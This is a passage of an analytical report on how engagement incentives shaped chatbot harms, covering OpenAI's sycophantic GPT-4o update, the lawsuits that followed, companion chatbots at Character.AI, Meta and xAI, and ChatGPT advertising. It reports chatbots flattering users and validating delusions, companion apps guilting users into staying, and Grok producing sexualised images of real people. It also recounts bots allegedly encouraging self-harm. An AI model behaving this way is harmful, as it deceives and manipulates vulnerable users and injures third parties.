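In October, Turley declared a "Code Orange", telling staff that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the newer, safer version of ChatGPT was not connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of daily users, so this meant at least ten million more people. In December, after Google released a strong new model, Altman declared a "code red" and told staff to put improving ChatGPT ahead of other projects. According to the Wall Street Journal, he also wanted them to make better use of signals from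 users, the kind of data that had helped produce HH.

Both alarms came too late to explain the April decision. The best evidence that engagement drove it is the four employees' account of the return rate and OpenAI's statement that favourable user data outweighed the testers' doubts. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* says that management approved HH to prioritise engagement, but the Times did not quite establish that. Users had also preferred HH's answers, which managers could sincerely have taken as a sign of a better product, and no published message shows an executive choosing HH for its return rate.

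Much of the evidence fits the view that OpenAI missed the problem in testing rather than knowingly releasing a flattering model. It had no sycophancy score that could have warned it, and it withdrew the update after only a few days even though the update had done well on its growth measures. The quick withdrawal is weaker evidence of good faith than it seems, though, because the flattery was already embarrassing the company in public.

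The lack of a test for sycophancy is harder to excuse. A researcher had described the danger of sycophantic models in 2021, and Anthropic had built a test for it in 2022. Under OpenAI's own rules, its models should not be sycophantic, and the facts in an answer should not depend on how the user phrased the question. That second rule is simple to check. A tester can ask whether lava is the only hazard in a volcanic eruption, then ask again while claiming to be sure that it is. A sycophantic model will change its answer. Praise for a business plan or a delusion is harder to score, but OpenAI was already working on tests and had not made them part of its release process.

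Georgetown Law also points out that OpenAI had lost many safety researchers over the previous year and had reportedly cut the time it spent on safety testing. This is weak evidence about HH, because more testing time would not have helped much if none of the tests measured sycophancy.

OpenAI had received more important warnings earlier. In 2020 its staff argued about Replika, an app that used the company's technology to offer artificial friends, after some users became dependent on them. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research, tested how the technology answered questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. She later told the Times that some harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". In March 2025, a month before the update, Altman and other leaders received a wave of strange emails from people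 who believed that ChatGPT understood them as nobody else did and was revealing the secrets of the universe. Altman asked colleagues to look into it.

OpenAI probably did not expect HH to hurt people when it released the update. It had counted its users hourly for two years but had no release test for flattery, and when the numbers conflicted with other evidence, it trusted the numbers. Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory predicts this neglect of unmeasured work even without bad intent.

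### What the figures on harm can show

The most direct research on ChatGPT's emotional effects predates HH. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), a joint study by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), collected 4,076 survey replies from users of ChatGPT's voice mode in late 2024. Only a minority considered ChatGPT a friend. The researchers also used software to look for emotional language in the conversations of roughly 6,000 heavy users. Most showed little of it, but for a few it appeared in more than half of their conversations.

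The researchers recruited 2,539 people for a 28-day trial, and 981 finished. Participants used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to personal topics, practical topics or no set topic. By the end, participants were less lonely on average but socialised less with other people. Those who spent the most time using ChatGPT were lonelier than the others, socialised less and depended on it more.

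Florida later cited this trial in a lawsuit against OpenAI, but the trial does not show that heavy use made people lonelier. Participants chose how long to spend with ChatGPT beyond the daily minimum, and lonely people may have spent longer. The trial had no comparison group without ChatGPT, and more than 60% of the recruits did not finish. The researchers did assign the voices at random. After adjusting for time spent, they found that people who used either voice were less lonely and less dependent on ChatGPT than those who used text.

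The study's safety researchers suggested prompting people to take a break during very long sessions. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, some colleagues thought the study was too small and poorly designed, and OpenAI did not adopt the idea until months later, after reports of severe cases. Meta had given similar reasons for stopping Project Mercury. OpenAI at least published the study's results, in March 2025. But a break reminder is a small change, so the company did not need strong proof of harm to try one.

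The Times found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. The count includes only cases that reporters heard about, so the true number could be much higher. Some of these people might have had crises even without ChatGPT.

Allan Brooks, a recruiter in Toronto, came to believe that he had made a revolutionary mathematical discovery. When he began to doubt this delusion, ChatGPT repeatedly reassured him. According to the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), he asked whether ChatGPT was only playing a role, and it told him that he was "deep in the woods of something real". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, examined the chat logs and found that ChatGPT had agreed with Brooks in 86% of its messages and flattered him in 91%. This is one extreme case, so it cannot show how common the problem is.

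OpenAI's October 2025 estimates of users in crisis cover far more people, and the company also estimated how many had become unusually attached to ChatGPT. The last column shows how much less often the updated GPT-5 gave poor answers than GPT-4o when clinicians judged both on difficult conversations:

| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | People, out of 800 million | Fewer poor answers from GPT-5 |
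|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 39% |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 52% |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 42% |

The Decoder puts the total at about three million people a week, roughly the sum of the three rows. If the estimates in the rows are right, that total is too high, because OpenAI says some people appear in more than one row.

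The estimates also cannot show whether conversations with signs of distress became more common under the flattering versions, HH and GG. OpenAI made the estimates after GPT-5 had replaced GPT-4o as the default, and it had not yet been searching conversations for such signs in the spring, so there is no earlier figure for comparison. A rise would also have been hard to detect. If a sycophantic update increased the number of users showing signs of psychosis or mania by 5%, another 28,000 people would be affected each week, but the share of users affected would rise only from 0.07% to 0.0735%.

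OpenAI is better placed than anyone else to find out how ChatGPT affects its users. It could compare signs of crisis between the groups in its A/B tests, although it would need much larger groups than usual.

### Safer models and the users who missed GPT-4o

After withdrawing HH, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat faults in a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B tests looked good. It also promised to give its testers' impressions more weight and sometimes to let volunteers try a model before launch. These promises address the faults in the April decision, but OpenAI can change them at any time. In July 2025 Georgetown Law noted that OpenAI had not published technical details of its fixes or arranged for an independent check of them.

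GPT-5, which OpenAI released that August, was less sycophantic. OpenAI reported that in its own tests, the share of sycophantic replies to prompts meant to provoke flattery fell from 14.5% to less than 6%. Outside the company, psychiatrists at Stanford University and the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media judged GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation.

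On more than 1,000 difficult conversations about mental health, OpenAI's automated grading found that the first version of GPT-5 behaved as intended only 27% of the time, compared with 92% for the October update. On emotional reliance, the score rose from 50% to 97%. The clinicians who graded answers for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. Six months after HH, OpenAI added mental health and emotional reliance to the standard safety tests for later models.

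When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with the safer GPT-5, some users complained that the new model was cold and that they had lost a friend. Within days, the company gave paying customers the old model back. In October, Altman announced that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and would let ChatGPT be friendlier again. He said users would be able to choose among personalities, and adults would later be able to have erotic conversations. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, despite renewed protests.

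A user who chooses a friendly tone is not necessarily choosing false praise, and OpenAI could reasonably offer that tone without the praise. But in his Code Orange, Turley had treated the safer model's failure to connect with users as a commercial problem. The company therefore had a financial reason to conclude that its safety problems were under control.

### The lawsuits

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI on 26 August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. It was the first suit of its kind against the company, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). The Raines allege that ChatGPT isolated Adam from his family and became his "suicide coach". He died on 11 April, two weeks before OpenAI released the HH update, so the update could not have contributed to his death. The case concerns earlier versions of GPT-4o and how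 their safeguards worked over months of conversation.

After the suit, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations. It wrote in *Helping people when they need it most* that its filters had sometimes let dangerous material through because they rated it as less serious than it was. But OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reported that the company told the court ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described having had suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it.

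Neither fact settles the case. A chatbot can recommend a helpline a hundred times and still give dangerous answers in between, and such answers are most likely to hurt a teenager who is already at risk. The Los Angeles jury faced much the same problem when it had to separate Instagram's effect on Kaley from that of her troubles at home.

Other families and users sued. In February 2026 a San Francisco judge, Stephen Murphy, agreed to coordinate 12 of the California cases and paused them until a trial judge could take over, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). They include the Raines' case and one brought by Brooks. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, filed three more suits in October, including one over the death of a 15-year-old boy, and expected them to join the coordinated cases. OpenAI had also tried to have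 a federal suit over a murder and suicide paused or dismissed because a similar case was under way in state court. A judge refused but did not decide whether ChatGPT was to blame, according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*.

Florida sued OpenAI and Altman personally on 1 June 2026. It wants civil penalties and an order to stop OpenAI from collecting certain data from children under 13 without their parents' consent, according to Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026). The complaint alleges many harms, from bad medical advice to help with planning shootings, and makes a stronger charge about sycophancy than the Times did. It alleges that OpenAI designed sycophancy as a feature to draw people into longer conversations, which supply training data and lead some users to pay for a subscription.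 Brooks did upgrade to a paid plan after ChatGPT told him his theory required it.

The evidence for deliberate design is weak. Florida cites a Washington Post analysis of 47,000 conversations in which ChatGPT told users "yes" about ten times as often as "no". An honest assistant might do the same if "yes" were the right answer to most of its users' questions. OpenAI also withdrew HH within days, which it would be unlikely to do if the update were working as intended. Florida's negligence claim needs less proof of intent, and OpenAI's May 2025 account supports it because the company admitted releasing the update despite its testers' doubts.

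Eight more states sued on 14 October 2026. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the states' complaints share lawyers and long identical passages, and that many of the claims resemble those Meta had settled in August.

Public complaint worked much faster than the courts. It got rid of HH in about four days, while lawyers were still adding cases to the California proceeding nearly 14 months after the Raines sued. But users complained about flattery they could see and found ridiculous. They did not force OpenAI to abandon GG, whose sycophancy was less obvious, and people deep in a delusion were unlikely to complain that ChatGPT agreed with them. In August, users' protests brought GPT-4o back.

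The lawsuits had some effect before any verdict. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, a month after the Raines' suit drew attention to the lack of them. Courts can also order a company to hand over internal documents. Georgetown Law asked in July 2025 who had approved the April update and what they knew about sycophancy at the time. OpenAI has not fully answered either question in its published account.

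## Companion chatbots at Character.AI, Meta and xAI

Some ChatGPT users grew attached to a general assistant, but other companies sell chatbots designed for attachment. A companion chatbot plays a friend, a lover or a fictional character and keeps up the relationship for weeks or months. Character.AI, a start-up, let its users invent the characters. Meta put companions into Instagram, Facebook and WhatsApp, and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, added them to its chatbot, Grok.

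### Why attachment raises use

Eom, Renner and Chinn argue in *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* (2026) that companion companies sell continuity. A user who has spent months shaping a companion's personality cannot easily take it to another app, and Character.AI charges for better memory and faster replies. Users' affection for their companions strengthens the kind of lock-in that Schneier and Sanders had predicted for AI assistants.

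Companion chatbots can also discourage people from leaving a conversation. In 2025, Julian De Freitas and colleagues at Harvard Business School examined 1,200 farewells on six companion apps. In more than a third of them, the chatbot replied manipulatively, for example by making the user feel guilty or hinting at something they would miss. In experiments with 3,300 adults, such replies increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. People stayed out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment, so a company that judged its chatbot by engagement would have mistaken their annoyance for success.

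More use does not always mean more profit. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) cites figures that 404 Media took from a court declaration by Character.AI's chief executive. The company spent $10 million a month on computing in 2025, while its monthly revenue never exceeded $5.3 million. It had roughly 20 million monthly users, so it spent about 50 cents a month on computing for each user and earned at most 27 cents. Character.AI had little reason to prolong chats when users paid a flat subscription, but the advertisements it added in mid-2025 gave it a reason to do so.

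### Character.AI and the Garcia case

The first warnings came from inside Google, where Noam Shazeer and Daniel de Freitas worked on a chatbot before they founded Character.AI in 2021. Google decided that year not to release it. According to a later lawsuit, Google employees worried that users might "ascribe too much meaning to the text". Shazeer has said that large companies face too much risk to their brands to launch anything fun. Google's concern for its reputation kept it from releasing the chatbot, but the founders took the idea to a company with less reputation to lose. In 2024 Google rehired them in a deal worth $2.7 billion, according to *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Dupré, 2026).

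Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of intimate conversations with a Character.AI chatbot modelled on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google that October. She alleged that he became addicted to the chatbot and that its replies contributed to his death.

The companies asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, citing the First Amendment's protection of speech. In May 2025 she let most of the case go ahead. She accepted that the company could rely on its users' right to receive speech, but she was "not prepared" at that stage to hold that a chatbot's output is speech. According to Courthouse News, she said the companies had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM are speech". An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of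 system that produces a chatbot's text.

Conway also held that Character.AI is a product, so Garcia could sue over defects in the app, such as the lack of age checks, but not over the ideas its characters expressed. Conway kept Google in the case partly because it had allegedly helped build the underlying model.

In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, the legal scholar Eric Goldman criticises nearly all of this. He argues that words strung together are plainly speech and that the real question is who is speaking. He also thinks the app's defects can't be discussed separately from what its characters say. He is probably right about speech, but free-speech protection doesn't rule out every duty of care. His claim that the First Amendment forbids mandatory age checks online became harder to defend a month later, when the Supreme Court upheld them for pornographic websites.

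No higher court resolved the dispute. FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* explains that a defendant has no automatic right to appeal when a federal judge refuses to dismiss a case. In January 2026, the parties told the court that they had agreed to settle, so no jury weighed the evidence on what caused Sewell's death. The parties did not publish the terms of the settlement.

Character.AI introduced a separate model for teenagers in late 2024. In October 2025 it announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November, though they could still use other features, such as making videos. The company said that fewer than 10% of its users reported being under 18, so the ban was probably less damaging than it would have been for an app that depended on teenagers.

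If Kentucky's allegations are correct, Character.AI's earlier measures were not enough. The state sued the company in January 2026, and *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges* (Oberoi, 2026) describes conversations from 2025 in which chatbots allegedly encouraged users to starve or injure themselves. Oberoi could not reproduce this behaviour in October 2026, after the company had added more safeguards.

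### Meta's guidelines for chatbots

Meta was open about its commercial interest in companion chatbots. In 2025 Mark Zuckerberg said that the average American had fewer than three friends and wanted many more, and suggested that AI could help make up the difference.

That August, Reuters published parts of an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold 'sensual' chats with kids, report shows* reprints the article. Staff and contractors who trained Meta's chatbots used the document to decide which answers were acceptable. The rules allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual" and to praise an eight-year-old's body, but not to describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved them.

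Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed these passages after Reuters asked about them. Andy Stone, its spokesman, called them erroneous and inconsistent with its policies, which prohibited sexual role play between adults and minors. He acknowledged that enforcement had been inconsistent. Somebody had drawn a line between acceptable and unacceptable ways to describe a child's body, which suggests deliberate thought, though a few bad examples could slip into such a long document by mistake. The Wall Street Journal had also reported in April that Meta's chatbots would engage in sexual role play with teenagers, yet the passages stayed in the rules until August. *Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids* (Hawley, 2025), sent that month, set a September deadline for Meta to hand over every version of the document.

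Two weeks after the Reuters article, Meta said it was training its chatbots not to discuss self-harm or romance with teenagers, as The Decoder reported. In January 2026, Meta suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters while it worked on a new version with parental controls.

Days later, New Mexico released internal messages from its lawsuit against Meta. In early 2024, child-safety staff had objected to companions made for romantic role play, particularly ones that posed as minors. According to the messages, Zuckerberg wanted to block explicit conversations with younger teenagers but otherwise favoured fewer restrictions than staff proposed. One employee wrote that the team had pushed to let parents turn the chatbots off, but managers had refused and said the decision was Zuckerberg's. Meta accused the state of selecting documents to give a misleading picture. The messages are mostly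 secondhand accounts of what Zuckerberg wanted, so they are weaker evidence than an order from him.

By the time of those messages, dozens of states had sued Meta over Instagram's effects on teenagers. Meta's own specialists had identified the risk and proposed a remedy, so the company could not claim, as OpenAI could about its flattering update, that it had no test for the problem. This suggests that the Instagram lawsuits had not made Meta cautious about its chatbots, perhaps because they had not yet led to payments or court-ordered changes to its apps.

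Still, Character.AI and xAI had similar problems without Meta's history, so the product and the competition to sell it are partly to blame. Meta also reacted faster this time. It suspended teenagers' access to the characters within five months of the Reuters article, whereas it took about five years to go from letting users hide like counts to hiding them by default.

### Grok and "user active seconds"

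Musk left his government job in May 2025 and began spending much of his time at xAI. At the time, Grok ranked dozens of places below ChatGPT in Apple's app store. *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, an early 2026 Washington Post investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, draws on interviews with more than half a dozen former employees of xAI and Musk's social network, X. Two people said that in meeting after meeting Musk championed a new measure called "user active seconds", which tracked how long people spent talking to Grok.

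Weeks after Musk's return, xAI released Ani, a flirtatious anime-style companion. The Post obtained and verified her instructions to be "EXTREMELY JEALOUS" and to expect the user's "UNDIVIDED ADORATION". The instructions for another companion called for a connection that "leaves them breathless and wanting more". These instructions are the clearest evidence at any of the three companies that staff designed a chatbot to use emotion to keep users engaged, because they do not depend on anyone's memory or a plaintiff's account.

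xAI loosened its safeguards over the same months. It had once told workers who label training data to skip sexual material, so that Grok would not learn to produce it, but by the summer it had dropped that rule. One worker on the image generator estimated that Grok complied with about 90% of requests to "undress" someone. X's safety teams repeatedly warned managers that the tools could create illegal sexual images of children. X's filters caught such material mainly by matching it against known images, and a newly generated picture would not match any of them. For most of 2025, xAI's own team for preventing major harms had two or three people.

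In December xAI built image editing into X, so that anyone with an account could ask Grok to alter a stranger's photograph in public. Users quickly began asking it to put real women in bikinis or sexual poses. The Centre for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, estimated that Grok produced 3 million sexualised images in the 11 days to 8 January 2026, about three a second, and that 23,000 of them appeared to show children. In *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) gave a narrower figure of at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women.

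These numbers are estimates, but causation is much easier to establish here than in the cases about depression or delusion, because Grok made the images and publishing them itself injured the people in them. Many of those people had never used Grok, so their injury was an externality in the strict sense.

Neither xAI nor X answered the Post's detailed questions. Musk said he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok", that Grok would refuse illegal requests and that the company fixed any failures immediately. His statement does not contradict the nonprofit's estimate, which also counted sexualised images of people who were partly clothed. Musk boasted about Grok's rising usage during the scandal. Its average daily downloads from 1 to 19 January were 72% higher than in the same period of December, and it entered Apple's top ten free apps. Publicity about the scandal may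 have attracted many of the new users.

Musk had a reason besides growth for loosening the rules. One former employee told The Verge that Musk regarded safety measures as censorship, according to The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*. That belief and the wish for more users both favored fewer restrictions, so nobody outside the company can say how much each contributed.

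### What studies of companions have found

Companions help some people, at least briefly. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reviews experiments in which talking to one reduced loneliness more than watching YouTube or writing in a journal, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. People felt better mainly because they felt heard. In another study, students who texted a chatbot every day benefited less than students who texted a randomly chosen peer. But the students who texted peers had briefly met them in person first, which may have given them an advantage. The review also cites a survey of 1,060 teenagers in which 12% had used companions for emotional or mental health support.

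Longer studies are less encouraging. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, assigned 183 people to spend ten minutes a day either chatting with Replika, a companion app, or playing word games. After 21 days, the two groups did not differ significantly in social health or relationships. *Living with AI Companions*, a September 2026 study, found that sustained companionship predicted lower well-being because users had less contact with other people. This is a correlation, and people may turn to companions because their friendships are failing.

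Ten minutes a day with an assigned chatbot is also very different from the months of nightly conversation described in the lawsuits. Researchers could not ethically encourage a lonely 14-year-old to fall in love with a chatbot, so they will probably never test the most worrying cases directly in trials.

In November 2025, Eom and colleagues interviewed 20 adults who had used companion chatbots for four months to five years. Some used them to work through their emotions or to write stories. Others described sexual or violent messages they had not asked for, and one had nightmares afterwards. Several knew they were dependent and carried on anyway, which weakens the case for relying on warnings. The researchers recruited from online forums for companion users, so the interviews cannot show how common these experiences are.

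Safety measures also hurt some of these users. One felt stigmatised "just for having a feeling" when ChatGPT switched to a more guarded tone, and another compared losing a companion in a model change to having it ripped from their arms. A company that has encouraged attachment can therefore cause distress by withdrawing the product, even with good reason.

### Does Section 230 protect a chatbot's words?

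Section 230, which shields internet companies from liability for what their users post, probably gives little protection for text that a chatbot writes. It covers information from "another information content provider", and the law defines a provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating the information. A stranger who posts on Instagram is the provider of that post, but Character.AI at least shares responsibility for creating the replies its model writes. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who co-wrote the law, have said that it was not meant to cover generative AI.

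A company may still be able to argue that a user invented the character and that another user's messages prompted the reply. A chatbot that quotes a web page word for word also resembles a search engine, which the law protects. But the user who created a Daenerys character did not write what it said to Sewell months later. Evelyn Douek, a Stanford law professor, told Reuters that a platform that produces troubling material itself raises a different question from one that lets a user post it, and that the law had not yet settled the matter.

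The defendants in *Garcia* based their motion to dismiss on the First Amendment, not Section 230. People who sue chatbot companies may therefore avoid much of the dispute over design and content that complicated the Instagram cases. They still have to prove that negligence or a defect caused the injury.

### Which constraints changed a product

Each company made its main changes after outsiders had objected, but the delay varied from days to more than a year:

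| Company | What came first | Change to the product | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Reuters asked about the guidelines, August 2025 | Deleted the passages on romantic talk with children | Less than two weeks |
| Meta | Reuters published its article, 14 August 2025 | Trained chatbots to avoid romance and self-harm with teenagers | About two weeks |
| xAI | Sexualised edits spread on X, late December 2025 | Stopped Grok's X account from editing real people into revealing clothing | Over two weeks |
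| Meta | Reuters published its article, 14 August 2025 | Suspended AI characters for teenagers | Five months |
| Character.AI | Garcia sued, October 2024 | Ended open-ended chat for minors | 13 months |

The companies responded fastest to publicity, though only on harms that embarrassed them. xAI first limited image generation on X to paying users, which critics said amounted to charging for abuse. Indonesia and Malaysia then blocked Grok, and Britain's communications regulator opened an investigation on 12 January. Two days later X announced the wider restriction, which it said applied to all users. The threat of losing access to whole countries may have mattered more than the outcry, but the events were too close together to separate their effects. The company promised to block the creation of such images only where they were illegal, and the Post found that Americans could still make them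 in the Grok app.

Apple and Google could have acted just as quickly. Three US senators asked them on 9 January to remove X and Grok from their app stores. Both apps stayed available, and Grok climbed in Apple's rankings.

In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including Character.AI, Meta and xAI, to explain how they tested companion chatbots for harm to children and how they made money from engagement. The orders did not require the companies to change anything. Seven weeks later, Character.AI announced its ban on open-ended chat, citing regulators' questions as one reason, so the inquiry may have added to the pressure from Garcia's suit.

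California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires companies to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. At least every three hours, companies must also remind users they know to be minors that they are talking to a machine and should take a break. Character.AI had gone further than this before the law took effect. People injured by violations can sue for at least $1,000 for each one. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill that would have kept children off many companion chatbots. Washington State passed a law in 2026, due to take effect in 2027, that addresses the commercial motive more directly because it also restricts manipulative techniques for keeping minors engaged.

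Damages deter a company less when it has little left to lose. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 with more than $50 million in debt, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. Legal costs contributed, but the company said in court papers that the business would have been unsustainable even without them (Koebler, 2026, *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*). On 2 December the company announced a winning bid of just over $32 million for the app. At $1,000 per violation, damages under the California law would roughly equal that bid after 32,000 violations. The founders had left in the Google deal long before these debts came due.

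The sale will also show whether Character.AI's voluntary commitments outlast the company. Forty attorneys general warned that the company's limits on minors were incomplete and that a buyer could reverse them, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). They set nine conditions for the use of customers' data, but *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (Rijo, 2026) found none of them in the draft contract. The company replied in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that it would not transfer the accounts or data of under-18s, and that the buyer was committed to its safety standards. The attorneys general want binding terms, and a bankruptcy judge in Delaware is due to consider the sale on 7 and 8 December.

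## Advertising in ChatGPT

Character.AI turned to advertising when its subscriptions did not cover its computing costs, and OpenAI has done the same on a far larger scale. In 2024 Sam Altman called advertising in a chatbot "uniquely unsettling" and "a last resort for us as a business model", according to Localogy's *Ads Arrive in ChatGPT* (2026). But on 16 January 2026 OpenAI announced a test of advertising in ChatGPT, which began on 9 February with adults in the United States who used the free version or the $8-a-month Go subscription.

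OpenAI took in $20 billion in 2025 and spent an estimated $9 billion or more on computing. It also projected capital spending of $115 billion by 2029, according to *ChatGPT Shows Ads*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Google and Meta can fund their chatbots from older businesses, but OpenAI has none. Most ChatGPT users pay nothing, so before the ad test they cost OpenAI money without directly bringing any in.

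On 31 August OpenAI announced in *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) that advertising was bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* put the number of advertisers at 20,000 in late August. MediaPost's *You're Not Hallucinating, ChatGPT Advertisers Jumped 67% In Just 14 Days* (2026) reported that the number had risen to 60,000 by 7 October and 100,000 two weeks later. The last figure covers everyone who had run a campaign since February, so fewer were probably advertising at any one time.

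A billion dollars is 5% of OpenAI's 2025 revenue, and a smaller share of its 2026 revenue if its other sales kept growing. The company aims for $2.5 billion from advertising in 2026 and $100 billion by 2030, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026). Advertising revenue would have to more than triple every year for about four years to grow from the August rate to $100 billion. Nate Elliott, an analyst at eMarketer, told Digiday that OpenAI would need to grow its advertising about 20 times faster than Netflix had.

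In August OpenAI was earning less than a dollar a year from advertising for each of its more than one billion weekly users. Its 2030 target works out to about $83 per user if it has 1.2 billion users. OpenAI can't close most of that gap by finding more users, so it will have to show more advertisements or earn more from each one.

### What OpenAI promised

OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) set out five principles. Advertising would support the company's mission by making AI more accessible. Advertisements would not influence ChatGPT's answers and would always be separate from them and clearly labelled. OpenAI would keep conversations private from advertisers and never sell users' data to them. Users could turn off personalisation and clear the data used for advertising, and OpenAI would always offer a way to avoid advertisements, including a paid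 plan. OpenAI also said that it did not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT and put users' trust and experience ahead of revenue.

Whether OpenAI puts trust ahead of revenue is much harder to check than whether a paid plan is free of advertisements, because the company did not say how it would measure trust or how much revenue it would give up.

OpenAI also set two limits that applied only "during our test". It would not show advertisements to users who said they were under 18 or who it predicted were under 18, and it would not place advertisements near sensitive or regulated topics such as health, mental health and politics.

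### How ChatGPT picks an advertisement

At launch, OpenAI matched advertisements to the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and the advertisements the user had responded to, according to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). Someone looking for recipes might see an advertisement for a meal kit. If several advertisers matched, OpenAI showed the most relevant one first.

By October the process had more steps, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026). When a user asks for a week of quick dinners, for example, the system turns the conversation into search queries and into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent its meaning, and looks for advertisements with similar numbers. A language model interprets the chat and proposes candidates. Other software checks that each candidate is eligible, relevant and likely to engage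 the user, and applies the advertiser's targeting and budget. An auction then decides the placement and price. After a final check for inappropriate or late advertisements, the chosen one appears below the reply, and a different model writes a neutral introduction to it.

Auctions that charge by the click usually rank an advertisement by its bid multiplied by the chance of a click. If a meal-kit company bids $2 and 1% of users would click, its advertisement is worth $20 per thousand appearances. If a supermarket bids $1 and 3% would click, its advertisement is worth $30 and wins. If OpenAI's auction works in this way, it favours advertisements that users are likely to click, which may not be the ones that serve them best.

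Advertisers don't see chats, memories or personal details. At launch they received only totals, such as the number of views and clicks. Since May they have also been able to install OpenAI's Pixel, code that reports what visitors do on the advertiser's own website. TechWyse's *OpenAI Adds oCPC Bidding, Product Carousels, and Mandatory AAM Deadline* reports that on 17 August OpenAI turned on another kind of matching for every Pixel on the web, unless the advertiser opted out. This matching uses details that customers type into forms on the advertiser's site, after software has scrambled each one into a code. The same email address always produces the same code, so OpenAI can connect a purchase to an advertisement without receiving the address.

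OpenAI's privacy principle restricts what advertisers learn from OpenAI. It does not restrict what OpenAI learns from advertisers, which has grown considerably since February.

The advertising models and code are separate from the system that writes ChatGPT's answers, so an advertiser cannot simply pay to change a reply. But Brin and Page's warning about search engines concerned a company's goals, which can influence both systems even when the software is separate. Google's ranking and advertising systems were also separate when its advertising executives pressed the search team for more queries. If OpenAI's managers noticed that a certain style of answer led people to ask more questions about shopping, they could prefer that style in the next model without connecting the two systems, though there is no public evidence that they have.

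### What changed in ten months

| | At launch | Late 2026 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence on answers | None, according to OpenAI | None, according to OpenAI | Repeated, but hard to test from outside |
| Avoiding advertisements | Plus, Pro and business plans had none; free users could opt out and get fewer messages | Still none on Plus or Pro | Held |
| What advertisers see | Total views and clicks | Also purchases and other results, but no chats | Held, with much more measurement |
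| Choosing between advertisers | Most relevant first | An auction, after checks on relevance and other matters | Narrowed |
| Data for targeting | Current topic, past chats, past responses to advertisements | Also the user's wider ChatGPT activity in some countries, and advertisers' "custom audiences" | Widened |
| Format | One card below the answer | Also product carousels, pictures during image generation and, in tests, sponsored agents | Widened, as OpenAI had said it would |
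| Sensitive topics | Nothing near health, mental health or politics | Nothing in "emotionally vulnerable, sensitive, or otherwise unsuitable contexts" | Reworded, with unclear limits |
| Time spent | Not a goal | Not a goal | Never tested |

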